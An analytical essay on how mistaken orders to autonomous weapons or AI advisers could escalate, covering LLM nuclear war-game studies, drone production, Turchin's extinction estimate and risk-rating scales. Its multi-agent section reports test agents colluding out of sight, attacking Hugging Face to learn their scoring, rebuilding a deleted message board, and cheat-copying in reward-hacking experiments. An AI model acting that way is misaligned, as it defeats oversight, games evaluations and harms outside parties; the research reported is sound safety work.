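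The two wars do not show how often accidents start real ones. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that Payne's accidents could only escalate the conflict. They had a 5% to 15% chance of occurring whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, and they happened 46 times in the 21 games. In both wars the accident also ended the game, so the leader responsible could not explain and the rival could not hold back, the two responses that mattered most between India and Pakistan.

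A much larger test produced a much lower rate of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has 9,514 questions, made by varying 151 scenarios. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

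Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counted. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest probably comes from the games themselves, which had winners, losers, accidents and sometimes deadlines, while Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions.

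For a military that wants advice from such models, the inconsistency may be more worrying than the average. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, the five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. It seems unsafe to assume that this pattern will hold in other tests, because *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier one, without the same focus on nuclear choices, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

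One objection to these simulations is that games are not war. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives this objection some experimental support. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that such goals cause the escalation, rather than a tendency in the models to escalate. They acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times, and that their players could make any move while Payne's chose from a list, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

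League and Dawson also noticed that in their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. If a model repeats history in this way, its behavior in the games is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of crisis, such as a robot army attacking by mistake.

Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. They cite a 2024 wargame about a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but those experts were also responding to a game rather than a real crisis. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how likely a real government is to retaliate. They are better evidence about software that advises governments, because they show that reframing a question, or just asking it again, can change the advice.

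### Many agents at once

The weapons and trading accidents involved conventional software. AI agents can also influence one another, and in 2026 researchers got their first detailed look at a large group of agents out of control.

In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that the main motive was to learn how OpenAI would score the test. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. Of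 the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The agents understood their instructions and disobeyed them, so this was not a command error, but it is relevant to how an order might spread. A kind of command structure formed without a human commander. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to that agent. A commander who sends an order to a few machines in a group like this can't assume that it won't reach others.

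The agents became less active after many of their runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had failed to produce anything useful. Nobody had recalled them. Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. He also reports that OpenAI once cleared the message board without realising what it was, and that the agents later set it up again.

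Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes the incident as a warning that failures can be strongly correlated across copies of a model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single unreleased model. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, for much the same reason that a recall signal needs its own communications system. He is less sure how far the agents corrupted one another, because most of those that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat.

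An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher decides what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most agents had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of agents in teams who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

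When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. This is only loosely similar to a recall, since nobody ordered the agents to stop. But it suggests that a bad example can keep influencing agents after it is withdrawn, so an army might need to remove a mistaken order from its machines' records as well as countermand it.

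Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. In the first round after the cheat, 11% of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Where honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the cheating did not always last.

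The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against concluding that one company's models are immune, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. An army that used several models might be better able to keep an error from spreading than one that used a single model, but it would also face more kinds of error.

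Some agents do object when others misbehave. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes another experiment from 2026, in which agents shared a library of mathematical proofs and fraudulent ones spread through it. According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the fraud. In one run the agents solved 37 problems honestly, then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes with a single trick. A robot that recognised a mistaken order would also be unable to stop the attack unless its designers had given it a way to do so.

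All these agents were working on code, mathematics or computer security, and Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of his experiments. These cases show that bad behaviour can spread quickly through a group of agents, but not how often it would start in a military system. Other failures are simple misunderstandings. OpenAI said in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had approved.

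### The cases nobody can count

The early steps of the scenario are the best documented. Wrong inputs and faulty releases keep happening, sometimes twice in the same week, and people have often caught them. There is little evidence on retaliation, and no recorded case of the most important combination, a large autonomous force and a failed recall. The Patriot units were few and chose their targets one by one, Knight's software controlled no weapons, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were software without robot bodies.

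No robot army has existed, so the lack of accidents involving one is not evidence that such an army would be safe.

The nuclear false alarms have a different problem, survivorship bias. If one of them had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians to study it, so the surviving record would look reassuring even if the world had only been lucky. Payne raises the possibility that the taboo on using nuclear weapons is more fragile than it seems, because every crisis available for study ended without their use.

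The number of known cases is also small. Suppose historians knew of 20 serious false alarms, and people had caught every one. If people normally missed one alarm in seven, they would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Twenty successes are therefore enough to rule out a very unreliable safeguard, but far too few to show that it fails only once in a thousand times.

Survivorship bias matters less for robot armies. An accident that killed 5 million people would leave billions of witnesses, so everyone would know if it had happened. The bias affects only the very worst outcomes, which are the ones that reviews with the strictest thresholds focus on.

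Secrecy limits what the public knows about the smaller accidents. The public did not learn of the American false alert of 28 May 1980, one of several that year, until about three decades later, when the National Security Archive published a memo from Brown to Carter that mentioned it. After the 1979 alarm, sources told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had been a minute away from calling the president. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

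Secrecy can distort the record in either direction. Hidden near misses make accidents look rarer than they are. But armies also rarely report wrong orders that someone noticed and corrected in time, and without those cases nobody can work out what share of errors the checks catch. The best-known examples became famous because they were frightening, so a failure rate calculated from them alone will probably be wrong.

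Companies can be quicker than armies to share their records. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the period they studied. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts to work with. The questions they agreed with the company did not cover whether its safeguards had worked. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they caught those agents making mistakes.

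## Testing whether a robot army could cause a global catastrophe

To estimate how large a command error could become, researchers have to consider how many machines a state could build, what they would cost, how many would get past defences, and how far the killing could spread, because past accidents are not enough to determine it.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people within several years "across at least several regions of the world". By that definition, a mistaken order that killed 5 million people in one region would not be a global catastrophe. It might become one if it started a war that killed people in other regions, because the definition also covers a series of directly connected events.

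Robots can attack only people within their range. A force along one border could destroy the towns on both sides without endangering anyone on another continent. The harm could become worldwide only if the army were already large and widespread enough to kill people almost everywhere, or if a local attack set off a larger disaster, most obviously a nuclear war.

### Turchin's estimate

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Turchin examined whether drones alone could kill everyone. He began with a deliberately oversimplified model that left out defences and the attacker's motives. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that one small drone could kill at most one person. Small drones with cameras then cost about $30, so the force would cost at least $300 billion, more than he thought even a superpower could afford. He concluded that the drones of 2018 did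 not threaten humanity with extinction.

He estimated from the largest military projects that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost $10 or less. He thought mass production could bring the price down that far, and perhaps to about $1.

This argument is meant to give only the right order of magnitude, but even that depends on the defences it leaves out. If defences stop nine drones in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many, and the price per drone has to fall to $1 to keep the total within $100 billion. Turchin expected defences to matter much less than that, because good protection would cover only a small group of people for a short time.

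Critics had raised several objections to the whole idea. Turchin accepted that each had some truth in it and rewrote it as a condition that would have to hold before drone swarms became a global risk:

- Drones are expensive, so the price would have to fall below $10, and maybe below $1.
- Defending against drones is easy, so defences would have to fall behind.
- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive before anyone can build such swarms. It would therefore have to arrive at least several years after drones had capable software of their own.
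- Nobody is likely to build a huge drone army and use it on civilians. The world would therefore need conditions that make this more likely, among which he lists arms races, intense global conflicts, cyberattacks and command errors.

Turchin adds a condition about how far the drones can travel. As with a fault tree, people who disagree about the conclusion can watch the specific conditions on the list. The last condition is the least clear because he does not say whether all of its elements have to be present, though a cyberattack and a command error look like alternatives.

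In his extinction scenario, advanced AI arrives late, a state builds up a large stockpile of drones, and someone accidentally orders them to attack all humans. He considers this technically possible and puts the chance at about 1%, which is "orange" on a colour scale that he and Denkenberger devised. The command error that triggers this scenario got one clause in their classification.

Turchin's 1% estimate is hard to use because he gives no time period for it and does not calculate it from his conditions. If there were five conditions, each with a 40% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the result would be about 1%, so the figure is not strange for a chain of that length. But a reader can't tell which condition he thought least likely, or how much the estimate should change if the chance of one condition changes. The estimate is also separate from the minimum 1% chance of extinction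 that he and Denkenberger assign to any global catastrophe.

An order to attack everyone, everywhere, would also be an unusual mistake. Most wrong orders would name the wrong town or the wrong day, and an exercise order that reached the live force would still refer to a particular place. An unlimited attack would require both an order without limits and machines without built-in restrictions. Turchin mentions simple restrictions that would make autonomous drones much safer, such as switching off after ten hours or staying inside a defined area. Either would probably prevent extinction, as long as the same fault did not disable it, although the drones could still kill thousands of people within those limits.

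His best argument that a state might own such an oversized force comes from the Soviet nuclear arsenal. He estimates that it was around 100 times larger than needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because planners assumed that few weapons would survive a first strike and get through. He thinks similar reasoning could lead states to build huge drone armies, which somebody might later use by accident against people they were never meant for.

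Turchin considers it much more likely that drones would contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war in which states also used nuclear and biological weapons, but he gives no figure. If drones alone killed nine-tenths of humanity, he thinks the survivors could carry on, but the added harm from drones might prevent this if other disasters had also struck. That would make robot armies mainly a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without causing one alone. It would not make command errors much more important, though, because most of the killing in a world war would presumably follow from orders that commanders meant to give.

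### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Turchin was writing during a public argument about *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional video released by the Future of Life Institute in November 2017. In the video, militaries develop tiny autonomous drones, terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears at the end and calls for action against such weapons.

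In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" and said that it failed miserably as an argument for a ban. He knew the subject well, having led the working group that produced the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. He did not deny that the technology was feasible. According to Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes his essay at length, he objected to four assumptions:

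- Governments will mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He pointed out that the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, but he accepted that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that nobody could prevent it.

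Tegmark, Russell, Conn and Aguirre published a detailed reply. By Turchin's account, they argued that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies, that defence is not easy, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. Scharre answered in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018) that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how politics and human institutions would respond, which is harder to test. He also expected non-state groups to carry out more drone attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, but not at a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

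The half of this dispute about terrorists doesn't matter for a command error, because no terrorist has to steal or coordinate anything when an army's own order goes wrong. Someone could accept everything Scharre wrote about terrorists and still worry about robot armies. The remaining questions are whether governments will build autonomous weapons in very large numbers and whether anything can stop them once they attack.

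Russell (2022) later wrote that lethal autonomous weapons are not science fiction, because "they exist now" and some armies already use them. This doesn't quite contradict Scharre, because Russell meant weapons that can attack without further human intervention, while Scharre meant a world in which terrorists massacre people with swarms of them. Such weapons can exist for a long time without terrorists using them in this way.

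### Why Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms would be enough

Writing five years after Turchin, Maas and colleagues used a much lower threshold, a million deaths rather than human extinction, but still thought drone swarms were unlikely to reach it soon, mainly because of limited production. They cited a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was larger, at about 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and a projected 9.6 million in 2030. They wrote that catastrophic attacks might become possible if that entire industry switched to making weapons.

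They also doubted that states would want such a weapon. Aguirre had suggested that a small killer drone might cost as little as $100, but Maas and colleagues judged that even at that price, swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. States with nuclear weapons already have something more destructive. They quote the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not as much as most larger nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people, so a drone accident on that scale would be one of the worst in history but would still kill far fewer than a million people.

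This reasoning about cost applies better to deliberate attacks than to accidents. A government that wanted to kill 100,000 people would compare the prices of different weapons, but one that killed them by mistake would have bought its drones for something else, perhaps to defend a border, and never made that comparison. The risk from command errors depends on whether states will buy very large forces for any reason.

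Maas and colleagues limited their conclusion to the near future and to existing political, economic and technological conditions. They acknowledged that it could prove wrong, because states might greatly increase production if they expected a war with an equally strong rival, and mass production might lower prices.

### Production since then

Those conditions have changed a great deal. In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ten million is about 120 times the number Janes expected all the world's militaries to buy in ten years. Zelensky has wartime reasons to quote a high number, but a seemingly independent figure is not much lower. Oral (2026), in *Pentagon'un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı* ("The Pentagon's $1.1 billion drone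 sums did not add up"), puts Ukraine's 2026 output of just one common type, which a pilot steers through a camera, at 6 to 7 million.

Growth in Ukraine's drone production has not obviously slowed. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the defense ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many.

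American numbers are far smaller. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. By September 2026 it had ordered about 30,000 and planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes delays in the existing orders to a lack of parts, and Oral notes that new American rules ban Chinese motors and batteries. So supply chains, one of the limits that Maas and colleagues stressed, still constrain the United States, though they no longer limit Ukraine much.

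Headline totals can mislead because they may combine attack drones with defensive equipment. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) describes about $782 million of deliveries to the American command for the Middle East. More than 24,000 of the items were for defence against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones.

The table uses Turchin's assumption that each drone kills at most one person. It also uses a price of $5,500 per drone, calculated by dividing the $1.1 billion cost of the American programme that Oral describes by its 200,000 drones.

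| Deaths | Drones needed with no defences | Drones needed if defences stop 90% | Cost of the larger force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 10 million | $55 billion |
| 10 million | 10 million | 100 million | $550 billion |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | $55 trillion |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion | $440 trillion |

Production no longer rules out a million deaths. Ten million drones is one year of Ukrainian output, by Zelensky's figure, and $55 billion is within the $100 billion that Turchin thought a superpower might spend. Production is still far too low for extinction. At 10 million drones a year, making one for every person alive would take 800 years, even without defences or losses. Turchin thought that technical advances could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s, but with three years of the decade left, the world is nowhere near that.

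The table is rough and could understate or overstate the danger. Fewer machines would be needed if each could attack repeatedly. But a country at war uses up drones quickly, so one that makes 10 million in a year would have fewer than that available at any one time. And a million deaths in one place would still not meet Maas and colleagues' definition.

### Price and defences

Price has moved less towards Turchin's scenario than any other condition. The average American drone costs about $5,500, which is 550 times his $10 limit. Powers notes that Ukrainian drones that intercept other drones cost less than $2,000, but that is still up to 200 times the limit. The comparison is not quite fair to Turchin, because these are working military machines and he was imagining something much smaller and simpler. Still, a state that wanted billions of drones would need a far lower price than any current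 military programme has achieved.

Defences have improved more than Turchin expected. Ukraine intercepted roughly 90% of incoming Russian drones in March 2026, according to *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (Livingstone, 2026). Defences have also become much cheaper. The United States had been firing Patriot missiles that cost more than $3 million each at Iranian drones, and then in eight days bought 13,000 interceptors at $15,000 each. This supports Scharre, who had insisted that countermeasures were real, more than it supports Turchin, who expected defences to stay expensive and out of date.

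A sceptic would have good reasons not to rely much on the 90% interception rate. The country that achieved it has years of practice, knows the drones' makers well, and is fighting a war in which everyone expects attacks. A city at peace might have no interceptors. The attacks by Iran that Livingstone describes still caused hundreds of American casualties and billions of dollars of damage. If a million drones attacked at once, a 90% interception rate would let 100,000 through, assuming the defenders did not run out of interceptors.

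Air defences are the best safeguard against a foreign attack, but they could fail after a command error because they look for enemy machines. If an army's own drones attacked its cities, the defences might identify them as friendly and hold fire, the reverse of the mistake Patriot crews made in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. A recall signal would then matter more than any interceptor.

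### One order for thousands of machines

Large numbers of drones form a robot army only if they can choose targets themselves and follow a common command. Current drones fall well short of this. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but that people steered most of them remotely and the drones did not really work together. He expected a shift to large cooperating swarms to take several decades.

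That may be too slow. Ukrainian troops have begun to direct groups of cargo drones, and Powers mentions a British agreement with Kyiv to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. Rajan (2025) finds that a growing number of deployed weapon systems already contain AI, and that these systems have spread faster than the rules governing them. Yet a million drones with a million pilots cannot all misread the same order the way a million copies of one program could.

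Swarms would make command errors worse for the same reason that Scharre says they would be useful. One commander can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide people into squads, platoons, companies and battalions. A swarm would not need those layers, because software could coordinate every machine at once. But each layer also contains officers who may notice that an order makes no sense. An army that removes the layers to gain speed also removes these checks and increases the number of machines that a single mistake can reach.

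Scharre gave a good example of an order that machines might misread. A government can tell its soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war. Soldiers have to work out what this vague order means in each situation, but most people understand the intention. Scharre was not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

One of Turchin's remaining conditions, a delay in advanced AI, looks less likely than it did in 2018, since AI has improved much faster than drones have become cheap. That weakens his extinction scenario, which needs a long period with mature drone swarms and no superintelligence, but it doesn't make an ordinary command error any less likely. Another condition, hostility between states, has clearly increased, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have given governments strong reasons to buy drones in bulk. But buying them for the front, or to protect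 troops, is different from building a force to kill whole populations, and the American and Ukrainian programmes show no sign of doing that.

### AI around nuclear weapons

A local attack could still have worldwide effects if it led to nuclear war. Maas and colleagues think military AI has significantly more potential to cause a global catastrophe this way, because the destructive power already exists and nobody has to build billions of machines. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone. They also cite research suggesting that smoke from a war with only 100 nuclear explosions could damage harvests enough to put up to 2 billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models, but the direct deaths in a large nuclear war would be many times a threshold of 10 million.

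They describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

1. A state lets AI authorise launches or choose targets. Few states seem interested, and senior American officials have said that a human will always take part in the decision. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that, once switched on in a crisis, could launch its arsenal semi-automatically if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin.
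2. AI speeds up a conflict and leaves people less time to decide. It could have this effect even before anyone deploys it, if leaders overestimate what a rival's systems can do and rush their own decisions.
3. AI fails in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electricity grid or a computer system that supplies intelligence.
4. AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for leaders to know what is happening. A third party could use it to push two rivals towards war.
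5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command systems. The victim may struggle to identify them quickly, or may mistake an intrusion into ordinary military systems for preparation for a nuclear strike.
6. Military AI in other areas makes nuclear powers feel less secure. For example, if cheap naval drones could track a rival's nuclear-armed submarines, a first strike might look more likely to succeed.

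A wrong order to a robot army is not on this list, but it could easily start the same process. Maas and colleagues distinguish nuclear escalation that a state chooses for advantage from escalation caused by incorrect information, a third party's interference, or a run of human and technical failures. If a government mistook a neighbour's command error for a deliberate invasion and chose to fire nuclear weapons in response, that would be escalation from incorrect information.

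The sixth route comes closest. Maas and colleagues warn that autonomous machines near a rival's nuclear forces could be destabilising even if their owner only wanted to watch, because the rival might take them for scouts ahead of a first strike. A mistaken order that sent a hundred unarmed machines to the wrong stretch of sea could therefore do more to start a nuclear war than one that sent 100,000 armed machines to attack a remote desert base. The owner might not consider the smaller mistake an accident worth reporting.

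AI could also make nuclear forces safer. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the "always/never dilemma". A state wants its nuclear weapons to work every time a leader properly orders their use and never otherwise, but safeguards against an unauthorised launch tend to make an authorised one harder. Well-designed AI might help with both, and might give leaders more reliable warnings and a few more minutes to think. Scharre remained cautious because of the 1983 Soviet false alarm. Petrov relied on knowledge from outside the warning system, while an automated system, Scharre said, would have done what it was programmed to do.

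His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, reasonably objected that modern language models do more than follow fixed rules. Developers can train them to be cautious, and they can reason about whether a five-missile attack makes sense. This weakens the comparison with 1983, but the models in Payne's war games could also reason about the stakes, and they often used nuclear weapons anyway.

The evidence for the nuclear route is stronger on severity than on likelihood. Maas and colleagues assign no probabilities to their six routes, and they note that the chance of a nuclear war is very hard to estimate because none has ever happened between nuclear powers. They say the danger depends on factors such as how quickly a state can launch, how well old command systems work with new software, and whether rivals are talking to each other. Several of these would also determine what happened after a command error.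 If the two governments had a working hotline, the one whose machines had attacked could explain the mistake within minutes, though it would also need to prove that the attack was over.

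## Scoring likelihood and severity

Reviewers estimate a failure's probability from its causal chain and the number of deaths from its scale. Few officials will read the full analysis, so reviewers usually reduce it to a rating. Turchin and Denkenberger use colours, while a team at MIT asked 272 experts to spread points over five levels of harm. Neither team rated a wrong command to a robot army separately. Readers can still work out roughly what colour it would get, but they can learn little about it from the experts' numbers.

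### Six colours

Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their scale on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how worrying an asteroid is. They wanted a scale that voters, policymakers and researchers from different fields could use. They thought policymakers tended to overestimate small risks such as asteroids and underestimate large ones such as AI. Each colour on the scale stands for a range of probabilities that one type of event will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Each colour also has a matching level of response, taken from a classification by Tonn and Stiefel.

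| Colour | Chance of extinction within 100 years | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Impact of a very large asteroid | Minor tax incentives |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Eruption of a supervolcano | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as large as the Manhattan Project |
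| Red | 10% to 100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing and strict regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 | An economy organised around preventing extinction |

The bands are wide because Turchin and Denkenberger think that nobody can estimate most catastrophic risks more precisely than to the nearest power of ten. They criticise a survey that put the chance of human extinction this century at 19%, because such precision is probably meaningless. Even for asteroids, which scientists understand much better than AI, they cite an estimate that an impact killing at least 10,000 people in the mainland United States might happen once in anywhere from 1,900 to 520,000 years. The green, yellow and orange bands each cover a factor of 100. Red covers only a factor of ten, because Turchin and Denkenberger wanted finer distinctions among the most serious risks.

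They also argue that more precision would rarely change what anyone does. A government would respond in nearly the same way to an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth as to one with a 25% chance. That seems right, but the example fits their scale awkwardly, because the scale marks 5% as orange and 25% as red.

### What colour a command error would be

The invented numbers in the worked example gave a 0.05% chance of extinction over a century, which is yellow. When one software fault could disable both the checks and the recall, the chance rose to 0.5%, which is orange. Tonn and Stiefel's table bases the response on the size of a risk, not on the cost of fixing it. A single engineering decision therefore changes the proper response from a major public programme to a Manhattan Project, even though the remedy in the example was a separate communications system for the recall signal.

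If every number in the chain could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could range from about 0.0006% to about 4%, which would change the colour from green to orange.

Turchin and Denkenberger let users move a risk up by one colour if it needs action within about five years. The disaster itself can come later, so a robot army that first appears in 2035 could still qualify if states settle the design of its command system in the next few years. The invented yellow result would then become orange. They warn against doing this too freely, because there will always be smaller but more urgent risks to distract people from distant ones, and they reserve purple for extreme urgency.

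Another of their rules could leave the command error off the scale. Each colour covers the total risk from one type of event, such as all asteroids, and they do not divide that total into smaller risks. If a wrong command counts as part of the risk from AI, it has no colour of its own, and a reader who looks under AI will find only the red given to AI as a whole. It could get its own colour as a separate type of event, but someone would have to estimate its risk first.

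### Why unaligned AI is red

The table above gives failure to control AI as its example of a red risk, which suggests at least a 10% chance of extinction. But in a second table, which sorts risks by size and probability, Turchin and Denkenberger put non-aligned AI at only 1% to 10%, which is orange for human extinction.

The most likely explanation is severity. In the second table, AI is in the column for the end of all life on Earth, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider worse than human extinction because no other civilisation could ever develop here. Three other risks in the same 1% to 10% row are in other columns and so have different colours. The fourth column below converts each risk into a rough chance of human extinction, using their assumptions that a global catastrophe has a 1% chance of leading to extinction and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming an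 existential catastrophe.

| Risk | Size of the disaster | Chance in 100 years | Rough chance of extinction | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Over a billion deaths | 1% to 10% | 0.01% to 0.1% | Yellow |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Collapse of civilisation | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 1% | Orange |
| Synthetic biology | Human extinction | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% | Orange |
| Non-aligned AI | End of all life on Earth | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% | Red |

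The first three colours match the conversion. AI is red only if its extra severity counts for about a factor of ten. Turchin and Denkenberger do not give such a factor, though they write that a runaway AI could spread through the universe and prevent other civilisations from appearing.

They also allow people to call a risk red when its probability is unknown. In their example, researchers could agree that an AI catastrophe is a very significant risk and colour it red despite the large uncertainties. This is reasonable for a warning sign, but someone who sees only the colour can't tell whether it stands for a probability above 10%, a lower probability of something worse than extinction, or an agreement among researchers who have no probability estimate.

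The same conversion helps in rating smaller robot-army accidents. The invented 1 in 1,000 chance that a wrong command kills a billion people came to a 0.001% chance of extinction, on the line between green and yellow. With Luke Oman's much lower figures, it would be white, or at most on the line between white and green. The colour therefore depends mostly on the assumed chance that such an accident leads to extinction.

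### How the MIT study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used a panel of experts instead of their own judgement in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). This MIT FutureTech study covered the 24 categories of the MIT repository and counted more than a million deaths, or at least $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers in between. Anonymity is meant to stop people from following the most famous person on the panel. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the reasons, and could change their own. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds.

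For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and loss of privacy. The table shows two of them.

| Level | Score | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | 2 | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
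| Substantial | 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 4 | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | 5 | Over a million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts scored likelihood and severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they thought details such as a share of national income would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

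### Expected severity

To rank the risks, the team turned each set of 100 points into one number. MIT FutureTech explains the calculation with an example. An expert thinks a risk has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% of being minor, 30% of being substantial, 15% of being severe and 5% of being catastrophic. Multiplying each chance by the level's score and adding the results gives the expected severity:

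(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The average is easy to calculate but doesn't show the chance of catastrophe, which matters most in a review of catastrophic risk. Suppose another risk has a 45% chance of being minor and a 55% chance of being substantial. It also scores 2.55 (0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 3), but it has no chance of killing even 100 people, while the first risk has a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe.

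This happens because each level adds one point to the score, while the harm grows far faster. Moving from negligible to minor raises the average as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. The top level also has no subdivisions, so a mistaken order that killed 2 million people and one that killed everybody would both score 5.

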